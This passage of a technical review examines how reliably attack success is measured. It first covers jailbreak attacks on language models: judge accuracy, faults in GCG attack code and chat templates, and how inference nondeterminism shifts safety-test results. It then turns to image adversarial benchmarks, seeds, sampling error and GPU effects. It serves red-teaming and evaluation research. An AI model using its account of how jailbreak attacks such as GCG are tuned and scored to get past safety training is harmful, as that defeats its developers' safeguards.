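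*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges on 596 answers from HarmBench's human-labelled validation set. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 (the share of flagged answers that were harmful) and a recall of 0.974 (the share of harmful answers it flagged). Three general chat models had precisions between 0.81 and 0.94, but recalls between 0.06 and 0.65.

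Suppose that 300 of 1,000 answers are harmful, a true ASR of 30%. At these rates, the measured ASR would be 35% with the classifier, between 21% and 24% with the chat model that has the highest recall, and about 2% with the one that has the lowest. These figures are rough because precision also depends on how common harmful answers are. Gao recommends correcting the ASR for precision. This would lower the classifier's 35% to 29%, but it would also push the 2% further below the true rate, so a judge with poor recall needs a correction for recall as well.

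A single correction for judge error may not suit every attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with human labels and finds that some attacks produce answers that are much harder to judge, partly because the text is distorted. If a judge misses more of one attack's successes than another's, it can rank the two in the wrong order. Testers comparing attacks should therefore have people label a sample of answers from each.

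### Three faults in jailbreak code

The team behind AdversariaLLM, at the Technical University of Munich, found faults in existing jailbreak software that change what the model receives or returns.

**Tokenisation filters.** Some attacks work directly on token IDs, but a real user can send only text, which the model's tokeniser splits into tokens. For example, an attack might place the token "flower" directly after the token "sun". Written as text, the two become "sunflower", which the tokeniser may read as a single token if its vocabulary contains one. The model then receives a different input from the one that the attack tested.

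Attack programs filter out such unreachable sequences by converting the attacker's tokens to text and back. Earlier programs checked only the attacker's part of the prompt, so they missed merges where it meets the surrounding text. The Munich team converts the whole conversation at once. On 750,000 candidate prompts from 3,000 runs of GCG, this filter rejected 56.4% and an existing one rejected 54.7%. The difference affected 94% of the runs, and in some cases up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the existing filter were unreachable.

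A faulty filter can make the attack success rate (ASR) too high or too low. If the tester feeds the token IDs straight to the model, the ASR can be too high because it includes successes on prompts that no user could type. If the tester converts the IDs to text first, the ASR can be too low because the model receives a different prompt from the one the attack optimised.

**Chat templates.** A chat template joins the messages of a conversation into one sequence, with markers for each speaker and the end of each turn. *AdversariaLLM* lists several errors: templates that differ from the developer's own, wrong padding or end-of-turn markers, and wrong length limits that cut long conversations. A model may refuse less or more reliably in a format that its safety training did not use. Some templates insert the current date, so the same test can send a different input the next day. The toolbox corrects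 the templates and stores every token that the model receives.

**Batched generation.** To answer several prompts at once, software usually pads the shorter ones to the length of the longest. With a standard generation function in the Hugging Face library, the answers often differed from those that the model gave to each prompt alone, by far more than rounding would explain. The Munich team wrote a replacement and counted how many tokens matched the single-prompt answer before the first difference:

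| Model | Standard function | Replacement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 23.05 | 40.95 | 1.78 |
| Zephyr 7B with R2D2 | 0.45 | 109.95 | 244.33 |
| Phi-3 mini | 54.50 | 45.55 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2 7B | 23.70 | 30.15 | 1.27 |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.30 | 52.15 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.50 | 52.85 | 7.05 |
| Average, as published | 22.10 | 55.60 | 2.12 |

The most worrying row is the one for R2D2, the adversarially trained defence that Mazeika and colleagues introduced with HarmBench. Its average match was 0.45 tokens, so more than half of its batched answers differed starting at the first token. Testing R2D2 in batches with the standard function therefore effectively meant testing a different model.

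The headline improvement of 2.12 times does not follow from the table, since dividing the published averages gives about 2.5. The paper also reports that the replacement reproduced the full 256-token answer 71% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 19% for the standard function. At that rate, the average match should be at least 182 tokens, not 52.85, unless the two figures come from different tests. The replacement clearly helps on most of the models, although Phi-3 mini got slightly worse, but the average gain is uncertain.

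### The gain of up to 28%

To measure the effect on attacks, the Munich team ran GCG against Llama 2 7B on HarmBench's non-copyright behaviours, once with an existing implementation and once with their own, using the same weights, data and attack algorithm. They sent the current prompt to the model at every step and counted a behaviour as a success once any step had worked. With the corrections, the attack success rate was up to 28% higher.

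The paper's introduction attributes this gain to correctness fixes in general, while its detailed account attributes it to the tokenisation corrections, which include the new filter and fixes for stray spaces and end-of-turn markers. The experiment therefore does not show how much batching or the filter alone contributed.

The paper does not specify whether 28% is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. From a starting ASR of 31.8%, HarmBench's figure for this attack and model, a relative increase would give 40.7% and a difference in points would give 59.8%. The paper's wording elsewhere slightly favours points, because it describes a rise in filtered candidates from 54.7% to 56.4% as "2% more", which is 1.7 points but a relative increase of 3%. This evidence is weak, so anyone quoting the 28% should first compare the two curves in the paper's plot.

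### How rounding changes an answer

Greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same prompt, even though it involves no random choice. It picks the token with the largest logit, and rounding can change which token that is when the top two logits are close.

Many language models run in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format with the same 8 exponent bits as 32-bit precision but only 7 mantissa bits. Between 16 and 32, its numbers are 0.125 apart, so logits of 20.05 and 20.02 both round to 20, leaving a tie to break. The older half-precision format (FP16), with 10 mantissa bits, stores them as about 20.047 and 20.016, which preserves their order.

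A changed token then becomes part of the input for every later token, so the rest of the answer can change too. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab sent one question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

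Researchers disagree about the cause. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, point to parallel threads, which may add numbers in a different order on each run. Thinking Machines Lab replies that the operations a language model normally uses to generate text add numbers in a fixed order, and that repeating the same matrix multiplication gives identical results. The order does change with the batch size, because a GPU divides the sums differently when it processes more or fewer prompts at once. The batch size on a shared server depends on how many other people are using it.

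The experiment supports this explanation, because all 1,000 answers were identical when the model ran with batch-invariant kernels, which are low-level GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In a separate test, these kernels increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of 34.35%.

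Batch-invariant kernels can still give different results on different hardware. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a method that gave bitwise identical results for linear layers, the model's large matrix multiplications, on three GPU architectures.

Higher precision also makes results more reproducible. Yuan and colleagues tested four models on two types of GPU, with two or four GPUs and three batch sizes. In BF16, over 90% of one reasoning model's answers to a set of maths problems diverged at some point between these setups, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit precision. Their method, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full 32-bit precision.

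Using 32 bits in only part of the model is less dependable. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 with FP16 on the same hardware. Recalculating the final layer in 32 bits when the logit gap was tiny made the two formats agree more often, but extending the recalculation to earlier layers reduced exact agreement from 63% to 44%.

### Safety tests and general benchmarks

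Most of the large effects come from general benchmarks. Du and colleagues found that between 49% and 100% of answers to maths and coding questions differed between the two formats. But different wording often leaves the score unchanged. On one coding benchmark, only 32% of a small model's answers matched token for token, but every answer had the same outcome when run as a program. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points in BF16 on a set of 30 competition problems, but only 1.04 points on the larger set where most answers diverged.

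There is less direct evidence on safety tests. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) varied the batch size on small models and found that 0.51% of safety labels changed. Kadadekar reviewed 63 of the changed cases by hand and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. Most of the others were reworded refusals that the automatic scoring had misread, so scoring error was a bigger problem than rounding. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.

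Across 15 models, the rate ranged from 0% to 2.39%, but these results did not receive the same manual check. There were 159 changes from compliance to refusal and 81 in the opposite direction, so batching did not consistently make models less safe. When Kadadekar reran 55 cases that had changed earlier, 22 changed again with standard kernels and none changed with batch-invariant kernels.

Two other safety results suggest larger effects. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports that one 7-billion-parameter model's vulnerability on JailbreakBench varied by 8.9 percentage points between inference engines, the programs that run the model. Changing the engine replaces much more code than changing the batch size, which may explain the larger effect. *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety* (2026) describes drift between runs of a model that reads images, even with the same weights, prompts, random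 seed and judge. It attributes the drift partly to BF16 and variation on the GPU.

| Source | What varied | Kind of test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | GPU type, GPU count, batch size | General | Over 90% of one model's maths answers diverged in BF16 |
| Du and colleagues | BF16 or FP16 | General | 49% to 100% of answers diverged |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Batch size | General | 80 different answers in 1,000 |
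| Kadadekar | Batch size | Safety | About 0.16% of labels changed, after manual review |
| *The Silent Hyperparameter* | Inference engine | Safety | ASR varied by 8.9 points |

These safety measurements come from models with at most a few billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. For now, a difference of one or two points between jailbreak results from different engines is too small to interpret.

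### Models that change behind an interface

Researchers can reach many commercial models only through the provider's interface, so the model or its filters may change between two runs. After Chao and colleagues released their stored prompts, GCG's success rate on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5%, which Chao and colleagues attribute to safety patches. The fall must have been mainly on GPT-3.5, because its published rate was 47% and GPT-4's was already 4%. Both models had dated version names, so a dated name may not guarantee that a model's behaviour stays the same.

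Where a model is run can also affect results when its weights are public. Chao and colleagues found that the attack success rate on some open models differed by 1 to 3% between local runs and runs through a hosting company. They accept both but prefer local runs, and the leaderboard records the date and type of each test.

A judge accessed through an interface can change too, which is one reason both benchmarks chose judges with public weights. Rerunning an old attack with a new version of a closed judge could produce a different ASR even if the target's answers were identical.

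### Which remedies carry over from images

Many remedies used in image benchmarks also work for language models with little change. Testers can check a reimplemented attack against the original code, run it on an undefended model as a control, and design attacks for each defence. Stored text attacks are easier to reuse than stored image attacks because text can be saved and loaded without being altered, provided that the record includes the template and the full token sequence. Image benchmarks check whether a defence harms normal performance by measuring accuracy on unaltered images, and language model benchmarks can do the same with harmless requests.

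The unlimited-budget check does not work for jailbreaks, because an attacker can already write any prompt and a successful one may not exist for every behaviour. A low ASR may therefore be correct. Planting a known solution, as Zimmermann and colleagues did for image attacks, would be a better check, but the tester would first have to build a language model with a known weakness.

Underflow affects image attacks that raise the loss on a label that the classifier predicts with probability close to 1. GCG instead lowers the loss on a response to which the model assigns low probability, so the cross-entropy gradient at the logits is large. Replacing the loss to prevent underflow is therefore less urgent than making text generation repeatable.

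The worst-case rule needs the most care because, with a fallible judge, every extra attack or answer adds another chance of a false success. On images, adding a weak attack cannot make a model look less robust than it is. If a judge wrongly flags 11.6% of harmless answers, as Llama 3 70B did in the JailbreakBench comparison, and its errors are independent, there is a 71% chance that it will flag at least one of ten harmless answers. A tester who counts the best of many attempts should have a person, or at least a second judge, check the flagged answers.

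## Repeating a result and reporting its uncertainty

A robust accuracy figure can change when someone repeats the test, even if nobody has made a mistake. The change may come from the attack's random choices, the selection of test images, the training of the defended network or the arithmetic on the GPU. Testers often fix the random seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator. This hides most of the variation without making the results more certain.

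| Source of variation | Effect of fixing the seed | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts and other random steps in the attack | Repeats the same search, which hides the role of luck | Rerun the attack with several seeds |
| Choice of test images | Selects the same images, which hides how the result would differ on others | Calculate the sampling error |
| Training of the defence | Produces nearly the same network, which hides how much the method depends on its seed | Retrain with several seeds |
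| Order of additions on the GPU | None | Rerun with the same seed, then on another GPU |

### Sixteen runs of the same attack

The DEEPSEC paper had no error bars. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, Carlini (2019) ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times and got a mean success rate of 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points.

Suppose a tester runs two attacks once each, and each result has a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The variances add, so the difference has a standard deviation of √(6.8² + 6.8²), or about 9.6 points. Two equally strong attacks would differ by more than that about a third of the time. Carlini concludes that many comparisons in DEEPSEC's table would not be statistically significant. For example, its success rates for BIM and PGD are 6.8 points apart. If those attacks vary as much as FGSM, which nobody has checked, the gap is no evidence that PGD is stronger.

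Averaging 16 runs reduces the standard error to 6.8/√16, or 1.7 points. DEEPSEC's published 30.4% was an ordinary result for a single run, but the 66% that Carlini's own FGSM achieved on the same network is almost five standard deviations above the mean, too far to be due to chance.

This much variation is suspicious. Standard FGSM has no random step, so every run on the same network and images should give the same result. Even drawing a new sample of 1,000 images for each run would give a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. Something else probably changed between runs, such as the trained network or a random element in the code.

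AutoAttack varies far less. Croce and colleagues ran it with four seeds on each of four networks:

| Dataset and norm | Mean robust accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 62.82% | 0.016 | 11.8 hours |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 78.80% | 0.000 | 15.1 hours |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 28.84% | 0.018 | 6.6 hours |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 25.31% | 0.010 | 1.6 hours |

On 10,000 images, 0.016 points is fewer than two images. An attack can give consistent results and still miss adversarial examples. The RobustBench package lists the first of these networks at 62.76%, six images below the four-seed mean, probably because the network's designers also used another attack. Running AutoAttack with more seeds would probably not have found adversarial examples for those six images.

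Random defences add variation of their own. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) covers networks that researchers evaluated three times. One network without added noise varied by at most 0.05 points under any attack. With uniform random noise in the input, the figure under Square Attack was 0.14 for a robust network and 0.34 for an undefended one. (The paper calls these figures variances but discusses them as percentages, so they may be standard deviations.)

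### Sampling error and paired comparisons

The choice of test images usually matters much more than AutoAttack's seed. If a share p of N images survives the attack, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

A robust accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points when measured on 1,000 images and 0.5 points on 10,000. The 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either side, so it runs from 62% to 68% with 1,000 images and from 64% to 66% with 10,000.

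Testing on the same images every time does not reduce sampling error. RobustBench publishes the identifiers of its 5,000 ImageNet images so that everyone can use the same set. The results show which network did better on those images, but the ranking could change on new ones.

When two attacks or two defences use the same images, the formula above exaggerates the uncertainty in the difference between them. Images that both attacks fool, or that neither does, cancel out. Let b be the number of images that only the first attack fools, and c the number that only the second fools. The two robust accuracies differ by (b − c)/N, and the standard error of that difference is approximately

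$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{N}$$

The same calculation works for two defences under one attack. The top two networks on Croce and colleagues' CIFAR-10 list score 73.71% and 73.10%, a difference of 61 images. If each had its own random sample of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be 0.62 points, about as large as the gap. On shared images, the answer depends on how often the networks disagree, as these invented counts show:

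| Robust only in the first network | Robust only in the second | Gap | Standard error | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131 images | 70 images | 0.61 points | 0.14 points | 4.3 |
| 1,031 images | 970 images | 0.61 points | 0.45 points | 1.4 |

The gap is convincing in the first row but not in the second. The second network is a modified copy of the first, so the two networks may well agree on most images, but only the results for each image can confirm this.

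Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, reports a test without attacks in which an ordinary image classifier and a version compressed to 8-bit integers labelled the same 7,854 images. The compressed version corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones, so accuracy fell by 0.15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.19 points. Average accuracy therefore shows no clear difference, even though exactly one of the two versions was right on 216 images.

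### More restarts make a stronger attack

Benchmarks usually combine random restarts using the worst-case rule, as if each start were a separate attack. Adding restarts therefore makes the attack stronger, rather than making the estimate of the one-start result more precise. If each start has a 5% chance of succeeding on a particular image, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% with ten independent starts and more than 99% with 100.

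*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a robust accuracy of 57.2% for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, using an attack with 100 steps and no restarts. Marius Mosbach, an outside evaluator, measured 52.9% with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. But Mosbach tested only 1,000 images, which gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the sample may account for part of the drop. RobustBench lists a network from the same paper at 54.92% on all 10,000 images. Running both attacks on Mosbach's 1,000 images would separate the effect of the restarts from the effect of the sample.

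To put an error bar on a ten-restart result, the tester has to repeat the whole set of ten restarts with new seeds, because the spread among the ten individual runs only measures how much the result of a one-start attack varies.

### Retraining the defence

Variation between training runs affects a claim that one training method is better than another, because a single network from each method could be unusually good or bad. A claim about one released network isn't affected.

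*Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports five runs each of adversarial training with and without a new method, ADR. Under 100-step PGD on CIFAR-10, average robust accuracy was 52.6% without ADR and 54.91% with it. The standard deviations were 0.182 and 0.128 points, so the gain of 2.3 points is far larger than the variation between runs. The paper also presents the lower standard deviation as an advantage of ADR, but five runs are too few to show this, because the standard deviations of two sets of five runs of the same method would often differ as much.

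*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) gives AutoAttack results over three seeds for a larger CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy without an attack also varies across seeds, so the seeds must have changed the training as well as the attack. Apart from networks that collapsed to 0%, the spread in robust accuracy was between about 0.1 and 0.9 points. At an ε of 4/255, the paper marks its own method as the best, with 62.12% ± 0.42 compared with 61.58% ± 0.12 for training with FGSM. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the 0.54-point gap has a standard error of about 0.25, which is weak evidence of an improvement with only three seeds.

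Certified robustness can vary much more between seeds than ordinary accuracy does. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds, then tried to certify the same 100 images on each. Ordinary accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. At an ε of 0.007, the average certified share was 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. They compare this spread with the gains of 2 to 10 points in certified robustness that 11 papers reported without confidence intervals, and conclude that such results are probably unconvincing.

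Le and Cao are right to ask for confidence intervals, but their largest figure comes from a steep part of the curve, where the average certified share fell from 81.6% at an ε of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. A shift of just 0.001 in ε between two networks' curves can make their certified shares at 0.007 differ by about 30 points. The networks also had ordinary training, and results might vary less for networks trained to be easier to certify.

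Le and Cao also warn against training many networks and reporting the best, since this amounts to tuning the seed. They split the 100 images in half to test whether seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other. On MNIST, the correlation between the two halves was at least 0.966, so some networks really were easier to certify. On photographs of the surface of Mars, which the networks classified by whether they showed frost, the correlation was as low as 0.311.

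### Differences between GPUs

A seed does not control the order in which a GPU adds numbers. For some operations that order varies from run to run, and it can also differ between GPU models, as *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes. When the order changes, an image very close to the decision boundary may get a different label.

This is rare for image classifiers in 32-bit precision. Rane took the labels that four classifiers gave on a CPU and counted how many changed under other conditions:

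| Change | Labels changed per classifier, out of 7,854 |
|---|---|
| Same test again | 0 |
| Batches of 32 images instead of 1 | 0 |
| Newer version of PyTorch | 0 |
| GPU with TF32 off | 0 |
| GPU with TF32 allowed | 1 to 9 |
| GPU in 16-bit precision | 10 to 26 |

The images were unaltered. Attacked images may be closer to the boundary, and their predictions may change more often. A long attack also gives small differences many chances to alter the search. However, the four-seed AutoAttack runs used GPUs, so their standard deviations of less than 0.02 points include any variation the GPU caused between runs.

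Small differences can grow during training. In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) trained 100 graph networks with the same seed and starting weights. The number of correct answers out of 500 still had a standard deviation of about 9, or 1.8 percentage points, across the networks. During testing, switching between deterministic and non-deterministic operations hardly changed average accuracy.

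Shanmugavelu and colleagues also created a worst case by running a second program, chosen to disturb the order of additions, on the same GPU. They report a largest drop in accuracy of 4.6%, for a targeted attack with an ε of 0.01. Their table shows a smaller drop for that attack, from 316 correct answers to 303, which is 2.6 percentage points or 4.1% in relative terms. Graph networks rely heavily on additions with no fixed order, so these figures may not apply to image classifiers.

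PyTorch has settings that select deterministic operations, which can make runs repeatable on one machine but not necessarily across different GPUs.

### The cost of pinning software versions

When Croce and colleagues added ImageNet to RobustBench, they found that the same network's ordinary accuracy could differ by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight images out of 5,000, between versions of PyTorch and its image library, torchvision. They suspected small changes in the resizing code and pinned the libraries, requiring exactly torch 1.7.1 and torchvision 0.8.2.

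PyTorch 1.7 came out in October 2020, and newer systems soon stopped supporting it. A user in the PyTorch forum thread *Install PyTorch 1.7* could not install this pair of versions under Python 3.11 and had to go back to Python 3.8. Newer hardware is a bigger obstacle, because PyTorch did not support NVIDIA's H100 GPUs until version 2.0. A tester who keeps the original pinned version therefore needs an older GPU, or has to use a much slower CPU for an attack that already takes hours on a GPU.

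RobustBench has since relaxed the requirement. Its dependency list on ecosyste.ms, recorded in July 2022, sets only minimum versions for torch (1.7.1) and torchvision (0.8.2), so two people can install the same release of RobustBench and get different versions of PyTorch. One of the project's two requirement files still fixes AutoAttack to a single revision of its code. The maintainers have changed RobustBench since that date, so testers should check the files in the release they install.

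Storing the resized images may be better than freezing all the software. Rane prepared the images once and gave every program the same pixel values, and moving from PyTorch 2.11 to 2.14 then changed no labels. If the resizing code caused the differences that Croce and colleagues saw, stored images would have prevented them. With stored images, a tester can upgrade the software and repeat the regression test.

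### What to report and record

A report should state the sampling error, the variation between attack seeds and the variation between retrained networks separately, with the number of runs used to estimate each. If they are independent, the total is the square root of the sum of their squares. With a sampling error of 1.5 points and a retraining standard deviation of 0.2, the total for one network is 1.51, so testing more images would help far more than retraining. With a sampling error of 0.5 points and a retraining standard deviation of 0.9, the total is about 1.03, and more training runs would help more.

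Other researchers also need enough material to check the result:

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Trained weights, a checksum of the file, and the code that loads them | Testing the same network |
| Image identifiers, and the images after resizing | Testing on the same inputs |
| The result for each image, before and after each attack | Paired comparisons and worst-case accuracy |
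| Adversarial examples, stored without rounding | Checking each success without repeating the attack |
| Norm, ε, loss, steps, step size, restarts, stopping rule and seeds | Running the same attack |
| Forward and backward passes for each image | Confirming that the attack ran, and comparing attacks at equal cost |
| Number format, TF32 setting, treatment of subnormals and deterministic mode | Finding numerical differences |
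| GPU model, and versions of the driver, CUDA (NVIDIA's GPU software), Python, PyTorch and the attack library | Rebuilding the system, or explaining why a new one disagrees |

A network's weights alone are not enough to repeat a result. Before version 0.2.1, RobustBench's loading code did not rescale inputs to the range that one CIFAR-100 network expected. Croce and colleagues say that this led to poor accuracy.

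Adversarial examples take little space to store and are much faster to check than to find. At 32-bit precision, 10,000 CIFAR-10 images need about 123 megabytes, and 5,000 ImageNet images of 224 × 224 pixels need about 3 gigabytes. Anyone with the network can check them with one forward pass per image, whereas repeating AutoAttack on the first CIFAR-10 network in the four-seed test would take almost 12 hours on the same GPU.
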